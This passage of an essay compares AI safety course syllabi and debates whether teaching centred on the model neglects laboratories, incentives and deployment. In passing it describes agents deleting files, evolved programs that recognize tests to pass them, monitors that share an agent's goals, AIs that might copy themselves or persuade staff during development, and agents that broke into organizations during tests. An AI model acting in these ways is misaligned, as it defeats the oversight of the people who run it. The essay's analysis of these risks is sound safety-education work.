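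Weidinger and colleagues call evaluation of capability "critical, but insufficient". A system that often makes false statements may do little damage if its users check them, and strong fact-checking institutions can limit the effect on society. The levels also influence one another. For example, if a system works worse for one group of users, that group may later suffer more of the wider harm.

The two broader levels are harder to use before release. A company can watch a few dozen engineers approve commands in a trial, but it can't observe hundreds of shops until they have the agent. Even then, an evaluator would have to separate the effect of AI on public trust from the many other reasons trust can fall. Capability tests are quicker and easier to repeat, and they are the main evidence about harm that could occur before a model has any customers.

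Developers may also prefer not to look beyond the model. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer who finds a dangerous answer can train the model to stop giving it. But a tester who builds a complete hacking tool around the model may reveal a danger the developer can't fix, and the developer would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders do this testing to warn defenders about what criminals will soon be able to do. A teacher could ask students who have just tested a model which of the three levels their result belongs to, and what they would need to measure at the next one.

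### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division between two professions. Upstream safety is work on a general model before anyone has settled on a use for it. This includes testing whether the model can evade human control or help to make weapons. Downstream safety is the older practice of assessing a complete system in the setting where it will operate.

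Their example of downstream work is a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it uses. In a factory the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Designers could not choose between these safeguards by studying the robot in a laboratory.

Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know how it will be used. An international standard for cars allows this and calls the component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues say they have found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor for each wheel, or one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and the analyst has to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

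They still think evidence about a model can support claims about its use, as one part of a larger safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In their sketch, one module covers the general model's abilities and safeguards, another covers a model trained and tested for a particular purpose, and a third covers the whole system, including monitoring and human oversight. Good test results for the general model would support only the first module.

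To connect the modules, McDermid and colleagues suggest turning general faults into specific questions. One such fault is distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. For a self-driving car moving from France to Germany, an analyst would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same also mean the same. Size also matters because it affects how far away the car can detect a sign. They take this kind of general fault from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the list that Raji and Dobbe found incomplete. The list can therefore be a useful start for analyzing real settings, although McDermid and colleagues say the method is speculative and needs more research.

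McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to trick a model past its safeguards may have success rates in the tens of per cent, while safety engineers may want less than one dangerous failure in a million operations. How much this gap matters depends on the setting in which the model is used. Suppose a trick works on the model 20% of the time, and two other safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000. If the three fail independently, an attack gets through 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or twice in ten million attempts. If the other safeguards are copies of the same model and the same trick fools them all, it gets through 20% of the time. Testing the model gives the 20% figure, but calculating how often attacks get past all the safeguards also requires knowing how the safeguards fit together.

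Proof that a model cannot do something dangerous would apply in every setting. McDermid and colleagues doubt that tests can provide this proof while nobody fully understands the models, and users may also adapt a model after its release.

Evidence that a model does go wrong is easier to pass on. The tester saw the agent delete files, but the shop still learns this only if the developer publishes her finding in enough detail. Even then, the shop can act on it only if someone on its staff can work out which of its files are at risk.

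## The case for courses centred on the model

Somebody has to discover that the shop's agent deletes files before a developer can warn the shop. That takes technical skill, which a course centred on the model exists mainly to teach. Barak has explained the focus of his Harvard course, though he was writing for students and fellow teachers rather than answering the critics. The other arguments that support this case come from discussions of policy or research, so applying them to courses is an inference.

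### Leaving a subject out is not denying it

Calling a course technical makes no claim about the subjects it omits. UMass Amherst tells students that *Computer Science 690S* (2026), titled "AI Alignment", will focus on machine-learning methods for aligning an agent's goals and behaviour with human values. Students who enrol on that basis have no reason to feel misled if the course doesn't cover regulators.

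Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, clearly thinks regulation matters. Before his course began, he asked for ideas in *Call for suggestions*. He wanted to cover misuse, bias, surveillance and arms races as well as misalignment, to learn from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, and to discuss regulation and companies' own safety policies. Yet he intended 80% of the course to be technical because, he wrote, "I get antsy if I don't get my dosage of math and code".

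He gave better reasons elsewhere. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* he told prospective students that the course would focus on the technical side of avoiding a catastrophe, especially measurement, because researchers have repeatedly improved on objectives they could measure. A few weeks into the term, he added in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he always fears students learn less when the lectures get too philosophical and there isn't enough hands-on experience.

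The argument from measurement is a good reason to teach measurement, but not a reason to choose the model as the thing to measure. Barak himself says that safety problems can involve complex interactions between people and AI systems. Students could count how often engineers approve a dangerous command as well as how often the agent issues one. If people improve what they can measure, a course that measures only the model may do nothing to reduce those approvals.

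Critics can also reply that a limit on a course easily turns into a definition of the field. *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026), the page of another AI safety course, begins its description by quoting Helen Toner's statement that AI safety "focuses on technical solutions". A critic can fairly object to this claim about the whole field, although the page later mentions norms and policies.

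Some of Barak's students seem to have finished the course with a broad view of AI safety. In the anonymous evaluations that Harvard (2025) collected, one student wrote that the course had shown how many different things "AI safety" can mean. Another expected AI to do harm in mundane ways, such as scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs. But these are individual comments about a course that included sessions on society, so they are a poor guide to what students conclude from a purely technical course.

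A third student complained that the course took the industry's safety work "as gospel" and left too little time to question the guest speakers. More sessions on organizations would not fix this by themselves, because students who want to know how a company treats bad news need to hear from someone it doesn't employ. According to the schedule for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), the guests who spoke on content policy and on the economy both worked for OpenAI. Barak disclosed his own conflict of interest and also invited speakers from rival companies and outside research groups, but he admitted that OpenAI speakers were easier to get.

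### What three sessions would displace

Even a teacher who accepts everything the critics say has limited class time. Barak calls his course a "tasting menu" and says that many of its topics deserve courses of their own. It had twelve meetings for teaching and a thirteenth for student projects.

Suppose a more technical course also has twelve sessions, in four blocks of three:

| Sessions | Subject | What students could not do without it |
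|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | How training works and how goals go wrong | Explain why an agent might delete files its user told it to keep |
| 4–6 | Supervising a model whose work people can't easily check | Judge whether a proposed form of oversight would work |
| 7–9 | Interpretability | Test a claim about a model's goals against its inner workings |
| 10–12 | Evaluations and attacks | Design a test that an agent can't pass by recognizing it |

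The critics might reasonably ask for one session on STPA, one on safety culture, and one on race incentives and outside oversight. Those three would take up a quarter of the course. Harvard's sessions lasted two and three-quarter hours, and its students reported working an average of about five and a half hours a week outside class. At that rate, three sessions would take each student about 25 hours.

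The first block has to stay, because the others depend on it. The second deals with a problem that the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe in *What Is AI Safety?*: as models improve, people find it harder to supervise them directly. One proposed remedy is debate. A second AI, often a copy of the first, challenges an answer, and a person who couldn't have assessed the answer alone decides which side argued better. To test such a remedy, researchers can choose a subject in which the model is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model using the remedy, and the expert judges the results.

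Students who never study this may understand oversight no better than an engineer who approves 400 commands a day. Cutting the second block would therefore leave them less able to improve an organization's safeguards, which is what the critics want them to do. The teacher could instead cut one session from each of the last three blocks, but would most likely drop the sessions in which students try a method themselves.

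Barak's students would probably have opposed the cuts. When Harvard asked how the course could improve, four respondents wanted more technical depth and none wanted more about organizations or policy. One of the four described the lectures on social effects as especially speculative. These students are not typical, though. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. Applicants had to replicate an experiment on misaligned models, which would tend to put off anyone interested mainly in policy.

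Rinberg adds a practical reason to favour technical work. A good assignment is hard to do and easy to check, and reproducing the main result of a research paper is both. He asked students to add a small twist so that they couldn't simply run someone else's code. He also thinks universities can help the field this way, because many safety papers report that a method worked without establishing when it fails. Some work on organizations is just as easy to check, such as listing what each NASA manager knew the night before the Challenger launch, but a plan for a channel that protects people who raise objections is much harder to mark.

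Critics can answer that organizations don't need sessions of their own. Fifteen minutes in each of twelve sessions is three hours, slightly more than one Harvard class. After testing an agent, students could spend those minutes deciding who at the company should see the result and what a customer would need to know. *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026* (2026), the page of a course on technical and societal approaches, describes a typical class as an hour with an invited speaker followed by an exercise. One reader replying to *Call for suggestions* proposed that students write a safety case and produce the evidence for it themselves. That project would require technical work and an account of the setting where people will use the system.

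Short additions to a class tend to take longer than planned. In one of Barak's classes, students worked in groups to write their own rules for how a model should behave. He found the discussion fascinating, but it took so long that he skipped some material and postponed that week's experiment. He also moved a discussion of companies' scaling policies to the middle of October. So a teacher who adds an exercise on organizations to every class should expect to lose more than fifteen minutes each time.

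### When outside safeguards fail

A model's dispositions, its tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, matter most when nothing else would prevent the harm. Suppose the shop's agent tries to delete something valuable in one job out of 100, and the shop's safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000. Over a million jobs, the agent makes 10,000 attempts and ten succeed. Training that makes the agent ten times less likely to try prevents nine of those ten losses. If somebody has switched the safeguards off, all 10,000 attempts succeed, and the same training prevents 9,000 losses.

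This supports O'Keefe's reply that some safety measures belong in the model, but the critics can use the same figures. Switching the safeguards back on would prevent 9,990 losses with the original agent, slightly more than the training prevents. Somebody switched them off, and studying the agent will not reveal why or why nobody noticed.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not the safeguards are working. An agent that could tell the difference might make most of its attempts while they were off. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes much simpler programs that distinguished a test from the main simulation. A researcher wanted to stop simulated creatures from evolving to reproduce faster. He paused the simulation at every mutation, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in an isolated test, and removed any mutant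 that reproduced faster than its parent. The creatures evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it, so they passed and the population still came to reproduce faster.

A model's dispositions can also determine whether a safeguard works, because companies sometimes use one AI to monitor another. Barak argues that many copies of a model are at present more like a group of employees, who can check on one another, than like one super-employee. He says this would change if models had lasting goals that stayed the same across jobs. A monitor would then share the goals of the agent it was monitoring, even though a diagram of the control structure would still show them as separate.

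This is the defence's best argument, because it gives someone who cares only about safeguards a reason to study the model. But Barak also says the situation would change if companies started deploying a model as a single entity that talks to everyone and has access to everything, which he thinks would be a bad idea. That would be a company's product decision, so students need to know about deployment as well as goals to tell how far they can rely on a monitor.

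### Harm before there is a customer

Many of the critics' examples concern a system in use in a shop, in a hospital or on a public road. Korzekwa, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that with advanced AI the danger starts earlier. He criticizes a type of policy proposal he calls the product safety model, in which a developer builds and evaluates a system, then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This suits a car with a faulty brake line, which poses little danger to the public until somebody drives it on a public road.

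Korzekwa thinks the model fails for advanced AI for two reasons. The first is that nobody can yet evaluate a finished system reliably. He cites a programmer who trained a system to sort images and got suspiciously good results within about an hour. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the system was sorting them by how long each took to arrive. It would have been useless on images from anywhere else. A more advanced system might also hide its goals from evaluators.

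His second reason is that an AI could do serious harm during development and testing. It might copy itself to other computers, exploit a hardware flaw, or persuade a staff member to help it. A program does not need much intelligence to spread. In 1988 a single malicious program reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day. The product safety model prevents harm by granting influence only to systems that have passed their checks, so it does little to stop a system that gains influence without permission.

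If Korzekwa is right, somebody has to understand what training is doing to a model before the model has any customers whose permissions and backups an analyst could examine. Alignment courses teach that skill. His argument also counts against a course that dealt only with deployment, such as one that taught students to assess finished products in hospitals and shops.

Korzekwa's argument doesn't count against studying organizations, because the AI is inside one before release. Managers at the developer decide whether a system in training can reach the internet, who watches it, and whether a worried engineer can stop the run. System safety also covers more than product safety. For example, the agent that Carlucci and colleagues analysed with STPA worked on its developer's own code and had no outside customer. A student who took Korzekwa seriously would want to know about both goal misgeneralization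 and safety culture in laboratories.

Korzekwa says he is not an expert on real product regulation, and that rules of this kind may still help in combination with others, especially early on. He declines to propose an alternative because he isn't sure which approaches are viable.

### Two ways to define AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask the more basic question of what should count as AI safety. They are writing about research, but they point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They also quote Paul Trowler, a writer on academic disciplines, who lists teaching among the activities that keep a discipline going.

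They propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. This includes work on both biased hiring software and an AI that might seize power. They expect that many researchers would agree with this definition if asked but follow narrower ones in practice. One narrower definition limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Another, the Engineering Conception, treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so work counts only to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods to AI.

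The name "Engineering Conception" suggests the outlook of a technical alignment course, but the idea is closer to that of the system-safety critics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take their main example from Weidinger and colleagues, and they list Dobbe among the writers who connect AI safety with safety engineering. Research on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization would still qualify, because they regard it as a way of identifying hazards. They say the Engineering Conception would exclude:

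- theoretical work such as Bostrom's on power-seeking;
- attempts to estimate how great that danger is;
- philosophical work on alignment, including what it means for an AI to be aligned;
- governance proposals, such as licences that depend on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the definitions by two tests. A good definition should explain why the research already called AI safety belongs together. An argument about power-seeking and a program that detects unusual inputs have no method in common, but both aim to reduce harm. A good definition should also help reduce harm in practice. If funders and governments favoured engineering methods, they would pass over useful work of other kinds, and companies could claim to care about safety while ignoring it. They are especially concerned about harm from autonomous agents, for which they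 think traditional safety engineering has no analogue. The control structures that Barrett and colleagues drew for agents with their own goals are an early attempt to supply one.

The second test is less decisive than it looks, because a field that chose its projects by how much harm they prevent would prevent more harm only if people could tell in advance which projects those were. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a year's work on interpretability will prevent more harm than a year's work on protection for whistleblowers. Reviewers who know a method can, however, tell good work from bad, which is one practical reason for fields to form around methods.

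The Engineering Conception may also have few supporters in the strong form that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. In the passage they quote, Weidinger and colleagues say only that system safety inspired their approach. Even the strong form might exclude less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. Leveson's idea of control includes laws and management, so a licensing rule could be one of the controls a safety engineer designs, but Bostrom's argument is harder to fit into that idea.

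### Whether a broad definition protects a narrow course

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss what courses should contain, but under their definition, the Safety Conception, a course on interpretability and a course on safety culture can both teach AI safety without having to borrow each other's methods. The definition therefore supports alignment courses against the charge that only the study of whole systems counts as AI safety, but it does not justify a course that calls itself "AI safety" and presents its own part of the field as all of it.

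They want research on social harm and research on catastrophe to appear at the same conferences, and they say AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. They argue that the problems often have a common source. Language models, for example, produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in the text they learned from. By analogy, a programme with separate technical and governance tracks, like BlueDot's, should give students on each track some work from the other. That would take far less time than making every course cover everything.

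The definition also limits what critics can ask for in the name of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on justice for people AI has already harmed, openness valued for its own sake, and questions about whether anyone has the right to hold a certain kind of power. A sociotechnical teacher may have excellent reasons to cover these subjects, but safety would not be among them under this definition.

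A teacher could apply the second test to a syllabus by asking what her students will do afterwards. A future interpretability researcher may benefit most from another session on interpretability, while a future auditor may learn more from drawing a control structure. Barak says he would consider his course a great success if its graduates worked on AI safety in any capacity, whether at universities, non-profits, governments or OpenAI's competitors. For students with such varied plans, a course that samples many topics makes more sense than twelve sessions on the model.

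## What current syllabi contain

Many courses publish their schedules, so anyone can check the claim of neglect by counting how many sessions each subject gets. These six give a topic for most of their classes, days or units:

- the eight-week reading group run by MIT AI Alignment, in its summer 2026 version
- Barak's graduate course at Harvard, from autumn 2025
- BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course of 30 hours
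- the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), which Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto teaches to graduate students
- Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), an intensive course lasting one week
- UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), a ten-week course with two lectures a week

They are not a random sample. The first three are among the best known, and the others happen to publish detailed schedules.

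### Counting the sessions

Each session counts once, under the subject that takes up most of its published description. Where a description lists topics under a title, the topics decide. The categories are:

- Models: how AI models work, and technical methods for training, testing, attacking, interpreting or overseeing them, or for tracing their output.
- Laboratories: how AI companies organize themselves and respond to risks and warnings.
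- Incentives: competition and other pressures on the people who build AI.
- Operators: the people and organizations that run or use AI, and what they do with it.
- Institutions: laws, regulators, standards and other outside oversight.

Forecasts, effects on the whole economy, career advice and sessions with no clear main subject count as "other". The count leaves out preparatory primers, quizzes, project presentations and a day of guest talks at Oxford with no announced topics.

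| Course | Sessions | Models | Laboratories | Incentives | Operators | Institutions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, summer 2026 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| BlueDot (estimate) | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toronto, autumn 2026 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oxford, October 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| San Diego, autumn 2025 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

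The BlueDot figures are estimates because BlueDot's course page describes techniques rather than the six units. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a participant's account, lists the nature of the technical challenge, safer training, interpretability and detection, harm minimization, and how to start contributing. *Technical AI Safety* (2025), by another participant, also describes a block on evaluations. Together, the two accounts suggest five units on models and one on contributing.

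The rows are easier to compare than the column totals because the sessions vary widely in length. A day at Oxford included a three-hour lecture and, for students on one doctoral programme, a three-hour lab. A lecture at San Diego lasted 80 minutes.

The schedules of the six courses support the critique on laboratories and incentives, since no course has a session mainly about either. They support it less on institutions, which get a session at MIT, Harvard and Oxford. At MIT and Harvard, only half the sessions are mainly about models.

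Somebody else could reasonably classify three of Harvard's sessions differently:

- The session on content policies counts under operators because such policies govern what people may do with a product. It could also count under laboratories, since a company writes and enforces them.
- The session called "Capabilities vs. Safety" has no topics listed and counts as "other". Barak planned to discuss companies' scaling policies that day, so it may have been partly about laboratories.
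- The session on 13 November has a title about emotional reliance and persuasion, but the topics under it are regulation, standards and audits. The topics may be left over from an earlier plan. If the title is the accurate part, Harvard had no session mainly about institutions.

At most two of the twelve sessions on Harvard's syllabus are about laboratories, and neither session's description mentions what happens inside a company when a tester reports a problem.

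Counting by main subject also hides topics that take up only part of a session, so a student who took these courses would have met more than the zeros suggest. Harvard's class on attacks covered protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it), which depends heavily on how a company controls its staff and computers. The BlueDot participant who described the evaluations block studied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in it. MIT's session on threats, counted as "other", covers power-seeking and bioterrorism but also gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as the economy and government come to depend on AI.

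The Toronto course comes close to teaching race incentives. One week covers repeated games, bargaining, commitment and collusion, and the same mathematics can be used to model two laboratories that both choose to rush. But the players in the course description are AI agents. Liokumovich could cover laboratories too by changing the players in one exercise.

The San Diego course has the highest share of sessions on models but is the least concerned with an agent's goals. Only one of its sixteen lectures has "alignment" in the title. Seven others cover attacks, poisoned training data, or watermarks that identify AI-generated text, and several more cover how generative models work. It is doubtful whether this counts as an alignment course. A course can therefore concentrate on models without adopting the agent-centric framing. This weakens the argument that the framing explains why courses leave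 out organizations, since a computing course may omit them simply because its subject is computing.

Compared with a few years ago, governance has a firmer place in at least one reading group. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) is a facilitator's account of the course that grew out of Ngo's curriculum. In week seven, groups studied governance by default but could instead choose agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents and goals are. The facilitator preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations and so had no governance session. MIT's current programme devotes a week to governance, with no alternative.

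### Government policy and how organizations fail

A course's policy session may cover governance without covering how organizations fail. MIT's governance week covers tort law, compute governance, American export controls on China, and the tools available to regulators. Tort law determines who has to pay for harm, so a student might learn whether a shop could recover its losses from the developer of an agent that deleted its backups. Compute governance means controlling the chips and data centres that AI needs. A student could master all four topics without learning why a tester's warning might never reach the person who decides on a release.

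Some sessions on institutions come closer to the critics' concerns. Oxford's fourth day, titled "Sociotechnical aspects of AI alignment", began with governance frameworks and coordination, the usual remedy for a race. It also covered security and the economic effects of AI, and ended with a practical exercise on policy. That day was a quarter of the course, a larger share than any other course in the table gives to institutions. Harvard listed standards and audits, which concern the evidence a company has to produce for outsiders. But an auditor sees what a company chooses to record, and would miss a warning that nobody wrote down.

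The outline of the USC course for engineers and managers includes safety management systems, the procedures an organization uses to find and control its own hazards, as well as assurance for machine learning. None of the six schedules includes safety management systems, though the USC course is for people who already have jobs in which to use them.

MIT AI Alignment changes its technical material quickly. Its spring 2026 unit on interpretability and evaluation covered tests of what models can do and what they tend to do. By summer, the description had replaced these with tests for deception and for whether a model can tell it is being evaluated. The four governance topics stayed the same. This may be good teaching, since research on models moves fast, but that pace also means organizers who want to keep a syllabus up to date will spend most of their effort on the part about models.

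### Courses and a textbook that do cover organizations

Hendrycks's textbook is the clearest counterexample to the critique. According to the contents list of the *Print edition*, the opening chapter describes four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AIs. Only the last is mainly about a model's goals. Alignment comes two chapters later, as one section of a chapter called "Single Agent Safety", a title which implies that a single agent is only part of the subject.

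The next chapter is on safety engineering. It starts with ways to break a risk into parts and to express reliability as a number of nines, so that "three nines" means a system works 99.9% of the time. It then covers principles of safe design and methods that trace accidents to failed components. The following section is on systemic factors, meaning causes in the wider system, and the chapter ends with rare, extreme events. Hendrycks draws lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear power plants, and his reading list includes Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and *Normal Accidents* by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some complicated technologies will have accidents however careful their operators are.

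A book by one of the field's best-known researchers contains these ideas, which system-safety scholars accuse the field of ignoring. But that doesn't show how many students read the book.

The Toronto course, for example, has no session on organizations and lists the book as suggested reading, so a student could follow every lecture without reading the chapter on safety engineering.

BlueDot is a different kind of counterexample because it spreads the subjects over several courses. It tells applicants to its technical course that taking AGI Strategy first is "not required, but strongly recommended". AGI Strategy, which it describes as covering incentives, risks and ways to contribute, takes 25 hours. Someone who follows the advice therefore spends 25 of 55 hours on a course that is partly about incentives. Adding the separate governance course brings the total to 80 hours, of which 30 are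 technical, so the full education is much broader than the BlueDot row in the table suggests.

The defence depends on how many people follow the advice to take AGI Strategy, and BlueDot's course page gives no figure. BlueDot also expects some applicants to come from a university group or their own reading. The critique would be fair for participants who skipped AGI Strategy. BlueDot now says it has trained more than 10,000 people, so publishing the number who took both courses could settle the question for a large share of the field.

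Universities divide the subject in a similar way. Stanford has a separate course on AI governance, in which law students write a research paper of at least 25 pages. Brown's AI safety student group, BAIST (2025), ran a policy programme that included a session on safety standards and regulations. It began with an introduction to machine learning, evidently because its organizers thought policy students needed some technical knowledge. The courses at Toronto and San Diego have no equivalent session introducing technical students to policy.

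CS 120, the introductory AI safety course at Stanford (2025), also scheduled a critic of the field as a guest speaker. Deb Raji, one of the two researchers who compared a standard list of safety problems with real accidents, was due to speak in November 2025. The schedule gave no topic. She was only one guest in a whole term, but her inclusion suggests that the course's organizers weren't trying to keep such arguments away from students.

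### Two surveys of curricula

Two published surveys cover more courses, but neither asks whether students learn about organizations.

Tan and colleagues looked for three abilities in the courses they scanned: recognizing how AI fails, planning and running tests, and arguing for ways to reduce risk. They also recorded each course's level, general orientation, assessment methods, and amount of technical safety practice. A month spent on safety culture would not count toward that last measure. So the common pattern they found, in which students learn about models and then test them, is partly a result of what they looked for.

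Their table also conflicts with their text, which describes every course outside Japan as providing at least some technical practice. The table rates Princeton's seminar and MIT's ethics courses as providing little or none. The scan is useful for showing what several well-known courses have in common, but not for ranking them.

Tan and colleagues also describe their own course in Japan, which had 35 students and met for seven weeks. Governance shared the sixth week with benchmarks, interpretability tools and artificial general intelligence. Under the rule used for the table above, the course would have no session on institutions. But a count of sessions would leave out the assignment worth half of the final mark, in which each team presented and wrote up a plan that had to identify who might be harmed and how.

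The other, much larger survey, *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and PD, 2026), examined 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top American universities. Only 83, about 9%, included any AI ethics. Most of those 83 were technical courses that gave ethics one or two sessions, commonly on algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

This is only indirect evidence about alignment courses. The 955 syllabi come from AI courses in general, and most students on those courses never signed up to study safety. Ethics is also a different subject from organizations. In a session on bias, students might measure how often a hiring model rejects qualified women, which is a test of the model. In another, they might ask why the company kept using the model after complaints, which is a question about the organization. Both sessions would count as ethics, but one on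 aviation accidents or safety cases might not, even though it is what the critics want.

The review is more useful as a baseline for comparing alignment courses with other AI courses. If nine in ten AI courses contain no ethics, leaving out social questions is normal in computing and didn't start with alignment courses. MIT's single week on governance seems well short of what the critics ask for, but more than an ordinary AI course offers.

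### Why reading lists may be narrow

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues offer a social explanation that might apply to reading lists. They study how an epistemic community, a group of people who share certain values and ways of producing knowledge, builds and maintains its field. They argue that recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other, and that members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. Money also helped, and in 2022 a fund associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for many of the community's projects until the exchange went bankrupt.

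Their evidence comes from activities such as web forums and prize competitions, not from syllabi, so extending the argument to courses is an inference. There are signs that courses do copy one another. The facilitator of the 2023 group had been a participant in 2021. The Toronto page refers students to lecture notes from three "similar courses", all of them university courses on alignment or AI safety, including Barak's. Rinberg published his *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* so that other universities could run something similar, and a grantmaker replied that her organization would be excited to see more of these seminars and might help with administrative costs. If other universities do model courses on Harvard's, they could repeat any gaps in its schedule.

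But every academic subject spreads this way, as former students become teachers and new courses borrow from old ones. To show that the culture of AI safety makes its courses unusually narrow, someone would have to compare them with courses in a neighbouring field, such as computer security. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community, in depth. A simpler explanation for the Toronto course's content is that its teacher was a mathematician and taught mathematics.

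A second possible reason is that teachers can only assign what researchers have written. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They gave a language model the titles and abstracts, and used it to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. In many of the comparisons, they credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

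One study of AI safety research by companies and universities found that the companies' work was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release. Words connected with risky settings and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, appeared in the titles or abstracts of 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in real products.

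The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety papers. Safety work of every kind made up only 16% of those papers, so the companies published about one paper on these risky areas for every four on safety. At the universities, the ratio was about one to two. Many of the papers counted in these areas were not about safety. For example, only 18% of those that mentioned finance were about safety.

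The keyword search will also have missed some papers. Its terms for medicine were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients would not have matched. Better search terms would raise the percentages, but they would have to match many more papers to change the overall result.

Citations may matter more than the number of papers, because teachers tend to choose well-known work. The companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities'. In Harvard's class on how companies train language models, for example, all five papers that students had to read beforehand came from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. That makes sense for a class on training, since those companies developed the methods, but a teacher who chose every week's readings this way would end up with a course about models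 before release.

The study supports only part of the critique. Strauss and colleagues measured gaps in research on deployment, which could help explain why courses say little about operators. They did not measure research on laboratory culture or races. A shortage of papers couldn't explain the missing sessions on those subjects, because teachers could use the Challenger report, the investigation of the 737 MAX or Hendrycks's chapters.

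### From the schedule to the classroom

A schedule records at most what a teacher planned to cover. Several of Harvard's entries still describe the experiment or the readings as "to be determined". Rinberg reports that the course had a lot of reading with only light enforcement, and that most lectures relied heavily on guests. The schedule would look the same whether a guest from a company spent an hour on a method, or ten minutes on the method and the rest of the hour on why her employer ignored it.

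Titles can suggest more or less coverage of organizations, incentives and deployment than a course provides. San Diego had a week called "Societal Risks", but the first of its two lectures was on differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about a person from a dataset or model. The table counts that lecture under models. The second lecture, on existential threats, ended with a discussion of students' own opinions, the content of which can't be determined from the schedule.

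Assessed work is often a better guide to what a course emphasizes than its session titles. Students on Oxford's doctoral programme had to write 1,500 words about an alignment failure of their choice, so the day on governance probably affected their grade very little. In Toronto the grade depends entirely on a research project. Harvard's project page, *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), lists the subjects of students' final projects as interpretability, alignment, attacks on models, and governance. One group studied a harm to users, "AI psychosis", in which people seem to lose touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot, although the course schedule gave little time to users.

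The reading groups are even harder to judge, because so much depends on who leads the discussion. After the session on interpretability, one of MIT's teaching assistants might ask who at a company would act on the results and another might not, though both would be using the same syllabus.

Harvard recorded most of its lectures and put them online. Two people could watch them separately, note how many minutes each class spent on models, laboratories, incentives, operators and institutions, and compare their figures. This would take each person about 30 hours and show how much of the neglect suggested by the titles is also present in the teaching.

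## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about causes

Leaving laboratories and operators out of a syllabus matters less if real accidents come mostly from the models. Four cases from 2026 allow a rough test:

- OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.
- Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during tests that a contractor had built.
- OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving Australia's Medicare portal and reported it to the government on 10 September.
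- OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing its alignment.

For each incident, we can ask whether a better-aligned model would have prevented the harm and whether better control by the organization would have. The developers wrote much of the evidence, and the incidents don't directly show what their staff had learned in courses, so any lesson for teachers is an inference.

### Agents with impossible tasks

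In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

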